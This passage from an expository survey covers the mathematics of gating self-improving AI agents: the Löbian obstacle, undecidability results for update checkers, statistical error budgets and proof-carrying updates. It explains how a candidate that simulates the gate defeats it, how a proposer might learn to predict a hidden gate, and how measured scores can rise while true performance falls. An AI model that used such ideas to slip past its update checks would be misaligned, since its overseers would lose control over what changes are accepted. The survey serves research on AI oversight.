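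The theorems also assume that the agent can reason about its own expectations without limit, but a real agent has not worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Demski and colleagues hope to handle this with logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities over time. The earliest probabilities can be almost anything, which is awkward for UDT because it tells agents to act on the commitments they would have made at the start. "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard", a 2018 post listed under *tiling agents* on a discussion forum, is one attempt to use logical induction for this purpose. Demski and colleagues have conjectured, but not proved, that certain extra conditions would give a better theorem, and they present even their finished theorems as mathematical sketches.

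### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Readers began to dispute the relevance of this work as soon as Yudkowsky announced the draft. One commenter pointed out that a self-improving AI could resemble many things, such as the Chinese economy or a chess program that adjusts its own strategy from game statistics. The commenter thought that, with perhaps ten billion possible models, work on any one of them was very unlikely to prove relevant, and that it was better to wait until it became clearer what advanced AI would look like.

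Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this. He granted that the formalism was very far from a realistic AI, but argued that simple versions of a problem should be tackled first. In his example, someone who can't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power doesn't understand chess well enough to write a program that plays it with limited power. A commenter added that a crude formal model at least lets people state exactly what it can't do, such as how the untrusted proposer fails once probabilities are involved.

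The sceptic was largely right about the systems that followed. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical approximations. The chess analogy is also weaker than it looks, because the rules of chess are the same for a perfect player and a limited one. Nobody knows whether a self-modifying agent built on a neural network faces the same problem as one built on proofs.

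Other commenters proposed avoiding the obstacle with a fixed meta-level, a part of the system that no update can change. One described an AI whose beliefs can change but whose reasoning and decision algorithms cannot. The same commenter saw a weakness in this, since a goal has meaning only in terms of beliefs, which can still change. Another said that learning already raises the question of trust, because an agent deciding whether to gather more information has to consider whether its later, better-informed self will decide well.

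Today's language models come close to this arrangement, because people write the training algorithm and the model does not normally rewrite it. But training could produce a model that plans and has its own preferences about later modifications, and keeping the training algorithm fixed does not determine what those preferences would be.

A fixed meta-level removes the logical problem if it includes the gate. A gate outside the agent that uses T(1) can approve version B, which acts on proofs in T(0), and then a thousand later versions that do the same. The theories do not get weaker, because the gate checks every version instead of each version checking the next. The drawback is that the agent cannot be allowed to replace the gate, and people have to justify trusting the gate on other grounds.

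Those other grounds would have to include ordinary evidence. Mathematicians trust Peano arithmetic although it cannot prove its own consistency, partly because no one has found a contradiction in it despite long use. An agent that reasons with probabilities could likewise treat proofs in T as very probably right. Yudkowsky's worry about accumulating risk has less force here because all versions share the same doubt about T. If T has a 99% chance of being sound, relying on it for a thousand updates does not lower that chance.

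The worry applies fully to evidence gathered anew at each update, such as a score on a set of test tasks, because each test is a new opportunity for error. Most of the relevant evidence about a language model is of this kind, because nobody can yet write down axioms from which to prove that a change to its weights is safe. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof for each update with a statistical certificate and limits the total risk of error over the whole sequence of updates.

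## What an automatic check on each update can decide

A gate outside the agent avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it is still a program, and no program can determine everything about other programs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues explain what this means for gates that accept or reject updates without human help.

In their model, an agent is a program that takes an input and either stops with an output or runs forever. The true score J(p) depends only on what program p does, and there may be no way to compute it. The gate V receives the current version p and a candidate q, and it must always stop with a verdict. It can have two desirable properties:

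- V is sound if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p).
- V is complete if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

Soundness alone is easy to achieve by rejecting every update, and completeness alone by accepting every update. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) points out that soundness rules out false acceptances by construction. A gate with a known error rate will make some false acceptances.

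### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

Moser and colleagues prove that no gate is both sound and complete, even for a very simple score. Let J be 1 for a program that outputs 1 when given the input 0, and let J be 0 for every other program. The current version p outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. For any gate V, there is a candidate q that does the following on input 0:

1. Run V on the pair (p, q).
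2. If V accepts, output 0.
3. If V rejects, output 1.

V always stops, so it either accepts q or rejects it. If V accepts q, then J(q) = 0, so q is not an improvement and V is not sound. If V rejects q, then J(q) = 1, so q is an improvement and V is not complete.

The first step requires q to run V on its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem (1938) guarantees that such a program exists. For any computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). Here, f takes a program e and writes a new one that runs V on (p, e) and outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. By the theorem, some program q behaves exactly like f(q). Programmers can build such a q by storing in it a template of its code with one gap. When q runs, it fills the gap with a copy of the template, which gives it its own full text.

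A coding agent that can read the gate's source code could include a copy of the gate in its next version, as q does. The proof also works for more realistic scores, such as average reward or the success rate on a set of tasks. It requires only that the score depend on behaviour alone and rank some possible behaviour above another.

The theorem describes a worst case. Every gate gives the wrong verdict on at least one candidate, but that candidate may never be proposed. Agents can still improve, and a gate can still be reliable on the updates it receives.

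### Rice's theorem

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, published in 1953. The theorem is about properties of what programs do, such as stopping on every input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops on w. Suppose that a program D could decide some property of behaviour, that a program that always runs forever lacks this property, and that some program g has it. For any M and w, we can write a new program that first runs M on w and then, if M stops, runs g on the new program's own input. If M stops, the new program behaves like g and has the property. If M never stops, the new program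 always runs forever and lacks the property. Applying D to the new program would therefore decide whether M stops on w, which is impossible in general, so D cannot exist. If a program that always runs forever has the property, the same argument works with a g that lacks it.

For a fixed p, "better than p" is a property of this kind. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Wiedermann with applying Rice's theorem to program modifications in 2012.

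Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, so a gate can always decide whether a candidate has fewer than 1,000 lines or mentions the email library. Such a check can also guarantee something about behaviour. If the library is the programming language's only way to send email, a program that never mentions it can't send any. But a gate that rejects every program that mentions the library will also reject harmless programs that never use it.

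### Search, chance and hidden gates

Moser and colleagues show that no gate can always return an improvement from an endless list of candidates that contains one, even if the gate can read the source code of the proposer that generates the list. For any such gate, there is a proposer that lists one candidate q, followed by endless copies of p. On input 0, q runs the gate on the proposer's code, outputs 0 if the gate chooses q, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the gate chooses q, then q fails. If it doesn't, q is an improvement, and the gate has missed the only one on the list. Rice's theorem does not imply this result, because the gate only has to find one improvement, not classify every program.

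Making the gate's verdicts partly random does not help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins and has at most a one-third chance of a wrong verdict on any pair. A deterministic program could run the gate on every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least one half. This program would be sound and complete, which is impossible. The argument doesn't rule out a gate that limits only false acceptances, since such a gate may reject any number of improvements.

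Keeping the gate's code secret makes the candidate that defeats it harder to find, but that candidate still exists. A proposer that sees enough verdicts or reviewers' comments may learn to predict the gate anyway. If the gate stores earlier decisions, then for each state of its memory, some candidate defeats it. Splitting the work among a proposer, a reviewer and a coordinator makes no difference in principle, because one program can simulate all three and their messages. The proof applies to the combined system as long as replacing the proposer can turn failure into success.

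If no ordinary program can decide a question, a gate that improves itself cannot decide it either. This follows from a proof in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) that a single ordinary program can simulate a process that keeps rewriting its own solver, evaluator and improvement procedure.

An agent sometimes needs outside information that no amount of further computation can provide. In one of Lu's examples, a person privately chooses one of two goals, and nothing available to the agent depends on the choice. However capable the agent becomes, it cannot work out the goal, but it can learn it from one truthful message from the person. The theorems about gates also do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because it isn't a fully automatic program, though the person may still judge badly.

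### Time limits and finite lists of candidates

Developers normally limit how long a test runs. Moser and colleagues show that a sound and complete search becomes possible if each program runs for at most T steps, each round has at most B candidates, and the time for generating each candidate is also limited. The gate runs p and then each candidate for T steps, and returns the first candidate that scores higher than p. If a candidate takes too long to generate, the gate skips it. The limits can vary from round to round, provided the gate can compute them in advance.

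The self-referring candidate no longer works. It would have to run the whole gate inside itself, but the gate may need T steps for each candidate it tests, so the self-referring candidate exceeds its limit of T steps and scores 0.

The method extends to agents that interact with an environment only if there are finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of moves, a limit on computing time per move, and known probabilities for what happens next. A simulated game can meet these conditions. On the open web, nobody knows the probabilities, so a gate can only estimate scores from a sample of runs.

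Developers can also check the gate's own rules exhaustively. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate that can receive only 72 different inputs. A check of all 72 confirmed five rules, including that the system proposing improvements can't edit the acceptance criteria and that the gate never accepts a candidate on out-of-date tests alone. With this gate, a small model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%. The exhaustive check does not show that the test results fed into the gate reflect the model's quality.

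The guarantee for time-limited search also applies only to the measured score, which counts what a program achieves within T steps, but the true score can move in the opposite direction.

### A rising measured score and a falling true score

Moser and colleagues give a construction in which every accepted update makes the agent worse. To put invented times on it, suppose there are six tasks and the gate allows ten minutes for each. Version 0 solves all six, but takes eleven minutes over each one, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes one slow task fast and breaks another slow task:

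| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | tasks 1–6 | none | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | task 1 | tasks 2–5 | task 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | tasks 1–2 | tasks 3–4 | tasks 5–6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | tasks 1–3 | none | tasks 4–6 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because each raises the measured score by 1. It can't detect the damage, because breaking a task that already counted as zero for taking too long doesn't lower the measured score. With more tasks, the decline can be longer. For any even number of tasks n, the measured score can rise from 0 to n/2 while the true score falls from n to n/2.

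None of these programs refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it. An honest proposer could produce the same pattern by replacing a slow, thorough method with a shortcut that works on only some tasks. A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score still accepts every step.

Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for routine checks and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. With a limit of fifteen minutes, the four versions would score 6, 5, 4 and 3, showing a clear decline. But the developers would need to have kept the old versions, because version 3 scores 3 under either limit, and testing it alone would suggest that the short limit had always been accurate.

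The larger limit can also miss a task, such as one that takes sixteen minutes. If developers kept raising the limit, a task's status would change at most once, from unsolved to solved, and would eventually be correct. Lu shows that no general procedure can tell when the last change has happened, even if each verdict changes at most once. Several re-evaluations with the same result are therefore evidence, but not proof, that the verdict is final.

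A real deadline removes this problem. If a repair is useless to a company after an hour, the company can define the true score as what the agent achieves within an hour, and a one-hour test measures it exactly for those tasks. Without such a deadline, Moser and colleagues consider it an open question how fast the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

Adding tests, another natural response, is not always enough. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, constructs a series of versions in which version t passes all the test cases up to number t and fails all later ones. The test set grows by one case at each update, so every version passes all the tests that exist at the time but fails on infinitely many other inputs.

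### Predicting whether a property survives the next update

Gumbau Mezquita also considers whether an algorithm could predict the effect of an update before it happens. He represents self-modification by a transition operator Φ, a computable function that takes the code x of any version and returns the code Φ(x) of the next. Starting from version x(0), repeated application gives an "evolution trace":

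x(0), x(1) = Φ(x(0)), x(2) = Φ(x(1)), …

The trace is a trajectory that the environment does not affect. It is static from some point on if all versions after that point behave identically, even if their code keeps changing.

Let P be a property of behaviour. The theorem says that no algorithm can decide, for every program x, whether x and Φ(x) agree about P, meaning that both have it or both lack it. It makes three assumptions:

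- If two programs behave identically, their successors also behave identically.
- A program that always runs forever lacks P, and so does its successor.
- At least one program has P and loses it in the update.

The proof applies Rice's theorem. By the first assumption, whether a program agrees with its successor about P depends only on the program's behaviour. A program that always runs forever agrees with its successor, and the program in the third assumption does not. Agreement is therefore a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so by the theorem no algorithm can decide it.

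The first assumption excludes many realistic updates. If a coding agent improves itself by editing its source code, two versions that behave identically but have different code may well get different edits.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that, under these assumptions, an algorithm can certify that a property will persist only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, P is the property of stopping on every input, and the update keeps the program's response to input 0 but makes it run forever on all other inputs. If the current version is known to have P, predicting whether its successor will have it is trivial, because the answer is always no. The undecidable question in this example is whether an arbitrary program has P at all.

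For some other update procedures, no algorithm can always predict whether P survives. Suppose P means that the program answers every question on a numbered list, and the update produces a successor that searches the old version's answers for a "yes" and replies to nothing until it finds one. For any program M, there is an old version that answers "yes" to question n if M stops within n steps, and "no" otherwise. This old version answers every question, but its successor does so only if M eventually stops. An algorithm that could always predict whether P survives would therefore solve the halting problem.

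Other procedures are easy to certify even though the system never stops changing. Suppose version n gives correct answers to the first n questions on the list and answers "unknown" to the rest. Its behaviour changes at every update, but each version plainly answers every question. The theorem does not apply because no update destroys P. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply to a system if Φ is restricted to a small set of permitted changes, but adds that this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement.

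The theorem therefore rules out a method that works for every program under every update procedure. A gate doesn't need such a method, because even if an agent can propose any program, the gate can reject everything outside a class that people know how to certify.

### Certifying a restricted class of updates

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, start from the same theorem and reach a more hopeful conclusion. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but engineers can build infinitely many systems that are aligned by design from a finite set of components and operations that they have proved aligned.

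The 2024 preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* gives a simple construction in which a judge program checks every output of the model and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If the model always stops, the combined system never produces an output that the judge would reject. This remains true after any change to the model, as long as the new model also always stops and no update can change the judge.

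The construction is only as good as its judge, and Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge the main practical difficulty. They also warn that a guarantee for single outputs doesn't extend to an agent that runs the model in a loop. For example, an agent could email a customer's password one character at a time, and a judge that checks each message separately might approve them all.

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar device in agents that rewrite and retrain themselves. Each call to a language model comes with a contract, a condition on the output that a trusted program can check. If an output breaks the contract, the agent samples another, and if necessary it uses a fallback that provably satisfies the contract. Before the agent is used, a verifier proves that its program meets the user's specification for every valid input and every possible setting of the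 model's weights. Training can then change the weights without a new proof.

In tests on four kinds of task, these agents never violated their specifications and performed better than the alternatives. On a program verification benchmark, they succeeded on 97.0% of problems, compared with 86.9% for the best other method. Banerjee and colleagues think the constraints help the search by eliminating bad programs early. But many programs that met a specification scored very low on the task itself, so a gate still needs a measured score to identify which of the agents that meet the specification are useful.

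If an agent is known to belong to a restricted class, passing a few tests can also guarantee that it is correct on every input. In an example from Lu, an agent has to learn whether the sum of a fixed subset of the last three digits of a binary whole number is odd, so there are only eight possible rules. Tests on the numbers 1, 2 and 4 check each digit separately, so they identify the rule and guarantee correct answers for all numbers. Tests on 3, 5 and 6 don't identify the rule, because a rule that uses the last two digits gives the same three results as one that uses only the third digit from the end, although the two disagree about the number 1.

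The guarantee depends on knowing in advance that the rule is one of the eight, and people have to get this knowledge from how they designed the system. Lu proves that no algorithm can always produce a set of tests sure to reveal any difference between arbitrary programs, even when there are only two and both always stop.

### Updates that carry a proof

A gate can also require the proposer to supply the argument for an update. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) credits to Necula (1997). The producer of a program sends it with a proof that it obeys the user's safety policy. The user's computer checks the proof, which is usually far easier than finding one, so the user doesn't have to trust the producer.

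For self-updating agents, the gate would accept an update from p to q only with a valid proof that J(q) > J(p). Checking a finite proof always finishes, and the gate is sound if the proof system is. The Gödel machine is the best-known design of this kind.

Such a gate can't be complete. It has to reject the self-referring candidate described above, and that rejection makes the candidate a real improvement. Moser and colleagues show that the gate misses infinitely many others too. Suppose that every improvement had a proof that the gate would accept. A computer could then list every pair in which q improves on p by working through all possible proofs. Take a q that obviously outputs 1 on input 0. The programs p listed with this q would be exactly those that do not output 1 on input 0. One could then decide whether any given p outputs 1 on input 0 by running p while checking the list, because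 eventually p would either output 1 or appear on the list. Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, someone could add those to the list by hand and the same contradiction would follow, so it must miss infinitely many.

In this argument, the candidate is obviously good, and the difficulty is proving that the current version is bad, since it may run forever without any proof that it does. A time limit of T steps removes this difficulty, because running both versions for that long proves their measured scores. When gates with such limits miss improvements, it will more often be because proofs about large programs are long and hard to find.

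*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a working program that starts with a small proof checker and replaces it with a series of more powerful ones, up to level 11. Before each replacement, the current checker verifies a proof that the next one is sound. The Löbian obstacle does not arise, because the proof has to show only that anything the new checker accepts could also be proved with the original rules. Later checkers can take bigger steps in a proof, but they can't prove any theorem that the first checker couldn't.

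Trust in the whole chain therefore depends on the first checker. Davis and Myreen used a different theorem prover to show that Milawa's logic is sound, that the original 1,700-line program follows that logic, and that the software running the program executes it correctly. They left a 200-line wrapper unverified. Milawa is a favourable case because its designers planned every level and could define exactly what makes a proof checker correct.

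*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies proofs to language model agents that keep writing new tools for themselves. The system, developed at Amazon, uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the code. If a change to the system breaks a proved property, the new version doesn't compile. An agent can add a tool by turning a procedure it has worked out into a program, but the program runs with only the agent's existing permissions.

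Eisenach and colleagues state what each of their main guarantees does not cover. For example, they have proved that a file tool can't name a path outside the agent's own directories, but the proof covers only the text of the path. A link inside a permitted directory could still point somewhere else, so the system checks links while it runs. They have not proved that agents can't forge permissions, and rely on the build process to prevent it. The guarantees concern what an agent is allowed to do, so an agent can use its permissions badly without violating any of them.

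## Limiting total error over many updates

A gate that relies on evidence instead of proof risks a false acceptance at every update. If that risk is an independent 0.1% each time, the chance of having no false acceptances is about 37% over 1,000 updates and below 0.01% over 10,000. A lower constant rate only delays the first one. But if the gate gets stricter fast enough, the total risk can stay below a fixed limit over any number of updates.

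### Error rates with a finite sum

Suppose that when the k-th candidate is not an improvement, the gate accepts it with a probability of at most

α(k) = 5% / (k × (k + 1))

| Candidate | Allowed chance of error | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% |
| 3 | 0.42% | 3.75% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 4.995% |

Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the first n terms sum to 5% × (1 − 1/(n+1)). The total approaches 5% as n grows but never reaches it.

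By the union bound, the probability of at least one error across all the tests is at most the sum of their allowed error rates. This holds even if the errors are not independent, which matters for a self-updating agent because each accepted update influences later candidates. The bound requires only that each test keep to its allowed error rate given everything that happened before it.

Wu and colleagues use this argument to limit the probability that a Statistical Gödel Machine ever accepts an update that doesn't raise its expected score. The expected score is the average over all the cases from which the gate draws its tests. There is therefore at least a 95% probability that the expected score never falls, as long as the scoring rule and the mix of cases stay the same and only accepted updates change the agent.

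Rejected candidates also have to count towards k. If only acceptances counted, a proposer that kept resubmitting useless updates at the 2.5% level would have about a 92% chance of passing one by luck within 100 attempts. Restarting the count after each product release would also void the lifetime guarantee. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that no candidate can change.

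### Measuring evidence with e-values

An e-value measures evidence as the winnings from a bet. The gate starts with an imaginary $1 and, on each test task, bets half its money that the candidate is better than the current version. If only the candidate solves the task, the money grows by half, and if only the current version solves it, the money falls by half. Otherwise the amount stays the same.

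The gate accepts the candidate if the money reaches $1/α. If the candidate is no better on average, the bet is at best fair, so the expected amount never exceeds $1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the money ever reaching $1/α is at most α. An ordinary significance test is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, so checking it repeatedly produces extra false acceptances. With an e-value, the gate can check after every task and stop as soon as it has enough evidence.

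Under the 5% schedule, the first candidate needs $40, which takes ten wins without a loss. The tenth needs $2,200, or 19 straight wins, and the thousandth needs about $20 million, or 42 straight wins. The required number of wins rises slowly because the money grows exponentially with the number of straight wins.

Real candidates also lose on some tasks, so they need far more testing. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many tasks are enough in a fixed-size test. For a 90% chance of accepting an update that raises the expected score by five percentage points, about 9,500 tasks are enough for the first candidate, 14,700 for the tenth and 25,200 for the thousandth. Halving the improvement quadruples these numbers, so small improvements are a bigger practical obstacle than long series of updates.

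### The price of a lifetime limit

Wu and colleagues measured this drawback in simulations. In one, an agent repeatedly adjusted the settings of a program that approximates integrals, proposing 40 changes in each of 2,000 series. A gate that relied on a quick test of eight tasks accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of the series. A gate with a 5% lifetime error limit accepted none, and its final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the quick test, but it used about nine times as many comparisons. A gate that allowed a 5% error rate on every test, without a lifetime limit, also made no errors and did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons.

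A second simulation used noisier tests. The lifetime gate accepted a non-improvement in at most 0.2% of the series, while the 5%-per-test gate did so in 3.4% to 4.0%. Nearly all of the per-test gate's additional errors were updates with no effect, and it accepted a harmful update in at most one of the 2,000 series in each setting. When the available improvements were small, the lifetime gate accepted an average of 0.32 per series, about a quarter of the per-test gate's 1.30.

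They also used the method to train a real image classifier. The first update raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the gate accepted it. The second had appeared 0.4 points more accurate during development, but in the fresh comparisons it corrected 401 of its predecessor's errors and introduced 405 new ones, so the gate rejected it. These two decisions show that the procedure works in practice, but they don't measure its error rate over a long series of updates.

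### Bounded risk and unbounded benefit

A gate can meet any error limit by rejecting everything, so a useful gate needs a second requirement. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Arsenios Scrivens states the two together. Let δ(n) be the chance that the gate accepts the n-th candidate if it is unsafe, and t(n) the chance that it accepts the candidate if it is safe. The conditions are

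δ(1) + δ(2) + … is finite

t(1) + t(2) + … is infinite

The first leaves a positive chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe update. The second means that if safe candidates keep coming, the expected number the gate accepts has no upper limit.

Scrivens proves that a gate often cannot meet both conditions if it classifies candidates by features that safe and unsafe ones share. For features x, let r(x) be how many times more common x is among safe candidates than among unsafe ones. If A is the set of features that the gate accepts, then t is the integral of r over A, weighted by the distribution of unsafe candidates. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, gives for any a > 1

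t ≤ C × δ^β, where β = 1 − 1/a

The constant C depends on a and on how much the two distributions differ, but not on the gate. If δ(n) is at most c/n^p for some p > 1, then t(n) is at most a constant divided by n^(pβ). When a is large enough, pβ is greater than 1 and the sum of all the t(n) is finite. For example, with p = 2, as in the 5% schedule, and a = 3, pβ is 4/3. The proof requires C to be finite for this a, which rules out features that are overwhelmingly typical of safe candidates.

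The theorem's impossibility result holds only for error rates that fall quickly enough. For example, the error rates 1/(n × (ln n)²) have a finite sum from n = 2 onwards, but raising each to a power β below 1 makes the sum infinite. The inequality then sets no limit on the total benefit, and Scrivens accepts that the best possible classifier may satisfy both conditions.

A further theorem covers any schedule over a fixed number of steps N. If the error rates add up to B, the best schedule allows B/N at every step. For a million steps and B = 1, the gate may accept one in a million unsafe candidates at each step. Scrivens assumes that the features of safe and unsafe candidates follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. Even the best classifier then accepts only about 87 of a million safe candidates, while a verifier that accepts no unsafe candidates and half of the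 safe ones would accept 500,000.

The total of 1 is a lenient limit. If all the candidates were unsafe, the classifier would have about a 37% chance of accepting none of them, as in the opening example. With a total of 5%, the same formula allows the classifier to accept only about eight candidates in a million.

The classifier does so badly because it gets a fixed amount of information about each candidate. Wu and colleagues prove a related result, that a gate will accept only finitely many updates if the evidence from any one test has a fixed maximum strength and the allowed error rates have a finite sum. Neither result applies to a gate that runs more tests as the series gets longer, as in the calculation that went from 9,500 tasks to 25,200. Such a gate can keep accepting improvements of a given size. A gate with a fixed set of test tasks will probably have to loosen its standard or stop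 accepting updates.

### Classifiers and verifiers in practice

The verifier in this comparison relies on the distance between the new weights and the current ones. Suppose the current version of a robot controller always stays at least a distance m from every obstacle, and changing its weights by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d. Any version within m/L of the current weights will then avoid the obstacles too. The gate measures how far the weights have moved and accepts any version within this "ball" without running a new simulation.

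In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested both approaches, mainly on a controller with 240 weights that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. None of the 18 classifier gates satisfied the two conditions. One trained in advance accepted 37% of unsafe candidates and 42% of safe ones, barely better than chance. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. The distance check accepted all 500 candidates without an error.

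The comparison is uneven because the classifiers judged random changes about 30 times as large as those given to the distance check, which would accept fewer than one in a million changes of that size. The 500 accepted versions were also all very close to the original. To move the agent further, the gate has to run the full safety simulation on a new version and draw a new ball around it. Ten rounds of this raised the controller's performance by about 10%, but in a typical run the safety margin shrank from 0.36 to 0.05.

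The experiments also do little to confirm the theorem. Most of the classifiers used a fixed threshold, and a gate with a constant error rate fails the first condition by definition. The distance check is also a yes-or-no rule about a candidate's weights. The theorem does not apply to it because the ball contains no unsafe candidates for the safe ones to overlap with. Knowing a region where every candidate is safe therefore helps a gate, whether the gate is called a classifier or a verifier.

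That knowledge can be wrong. In a version of the task with a robot arm and extra obstacles, one of five runs accepted six unsafe candidates in 400 checks, which a valid bound would have prevented. For a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, Scrivens could only estimate L. The distance check accepted 79% of 200 training steps, and the full safety test, with ten hostile prompts, found no failures. With 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 full tests, and the final version also failed. The distance check can only extend a finding of safety to nearby versions, so it is no more reliable than the test that produced the finding.

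### Limiting the share of wrong updates

If most wrong updates do little damage, a gate can allow more of them in return for more improvements. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit what they call the false evolution rate:

expected value of (unacceptable updates accepted / all updates accepted)

An update is unacceptable if it lowers the expected score by at least a chosen tolerance ε. If the gate accepts nothing, the share of accepted updates that are unacceptable counts as zero. The measure is modelled on the false discovery rate, which scientists use when they test thousands of hypotheses and can accept a few false findings.

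Their method, TRUST, divides an error budget q among the rounds. If c is the charge for a round and the gate has already accepted R updates, the allowed error rate for the next test is

α = c × (R + 1)

If a budget of 30% is spread evenly over 30 rounds, each round gets 1%, so the first candidate needs an e-value of 100 to be accepted. After nine acceptances, the next candidate needs an e-value of only 10. Under the 5% lifetime schedule, the required e-value is at least 2,200 by the tenth test.

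To prove the limit, suppose the gate accepts an unacceptable update after R others. That update makes up at most 1/(R+1) of all the updates accepted by the end, and the chance of accepting it is at most c × (R+1), where c is its charge. Multiplying the two gives c, and the charges add up to at most q. A language model can set the charges, giving larger ones to candidates that look promising, as long as it does so before the test. Bad choices waste part of the budget but do not break the limit.

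Gao and colleagues compared gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models, with 30 rounds per run. A greedy gate accepted any candidate that scored higher than the current version on the validation tasks. On average, 45.59% of the updates it accepted were not improvements on separate test tasks, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. Two lifetime gates based on Wu and colleagues' work accepted only three updates in total across all runs, which is unsurprising with just 200 validation tasks.

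The effect on the final scores was much smaller. TRUST gained an average of 24.8 percentage points across the six combinations of model and benchmark, and the greedy gate gained 23.6. Apparently, either the greedy gate's wrong updates did little harm or later updates made up for them. TRUST had a clearer advantage in stability. Its largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 for the greedy gate.

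The guarantee is also much weaker than the observed 2.78%. Gao and colleagues set the budget at 30% and the tolerance at ten percentage points, so the theorem permits up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lower performance by ten points or more. An update that lowers performance by nine points doesn't count as an error, so five of them could lower it by 45 points without affecting the false evolution rate. This kind of decline is known as "bio-creep", and Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study of it in medical software by Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon.

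The theorem also assumes that reusing the validation tasks inflates a candidate's apparent score by no more than a chosen amount. On one benchmark, 23% of accepted updates were not improvements when this inflation was left uncorrected, and that share fell to zero with the strongest correction tested. Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right amount from data.

### When one error is too many

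Suppose an agent accepts 200 updates, of which at most 5% are harmful on average. That allows an average of ten harmful updates. If each makes the agent fail a few more tasks and its developers can restore an earlier version, ten may be acceptable in exchange for the other 190. But if one makes the agent publish a customer database, restoring an earlier version doesn't make the data private again. That update adds 1/200 to the false evolution rate, the same as one that slightly lowers a benchmark score.

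A limit on the share is therefore unsuitable for updates that could do irreparable harm. A limit on the chance of any error suits them better, and it can be far below 5%. With a lifetime limit of 0.1%, which is 50 times stricter, the thousandth candidate in the betting example needs 52 straight wins instead of 42, or about a quarter more evidence. The bigger drawback is that the gate misses improvements whose effects are too small to prove.

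A company could use both limits, with a strict lifetime error budget for updates that affect permissions, backups or payments and a limit on the share of errors among the rest. Someone outside the agent would have to sort updates into the two groups. Because an update to a memory file can change how the agent uses its permissions, sorting updates may be as hard as judging them.

### Adding up guaranteed gains

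A lifetime limit can also guarantee a total gain. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, examine agents that edit their own harness in response to failed tasks. Such an update may fix the failures but break something that used to work. If Z is the agent's failure rate, the change in its expected score is at least

L − (1 − Z) × D

where L is the contribution from tasks that the agent now fails, and D is the average size of the change on tasks that it now solves. If the agent fails 40% of tasks, an update that adds ten points through failed tasks and changes the others by at most five points on average gains at least 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 7 points.

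The gate estimates these quantities, allows for errors in the estimates, and accepts an update only if the guaranteed gain is still positive. By the union bound, all the guarantees hold at once with high probability, so the total gain is at least their sum. This also limits the number of updates. If an agent starts at 61% and every accepted update guarantees at least one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 39 updates.

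In practice, the gate may have to stop approving updates earlier. It sets in advance how much change it allows on tasks that the agent already solves, and counts that full allowance as a possible loss. As the agent nears a perfect score, fixing the remaining failures can no longer gain enough to outweigh that loss. For example, if the gate allows a five-point change on pass-or-fail tasks and its estimates may be off by three points in total, it cannot approve any further update once the agent passes about 92% of tasks.

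This ceiling comes from the rule, not the agent. Cai and colleagues show that another rule, which measures how much each candidate actually loses on solved tasks, can approve improvements above the ceiling. However, the evidence needed still grows as the score approaches its maximum. They prove that, in the worst case, halving the remaining gap at least doubles the lower bound on the expected number of test runs.

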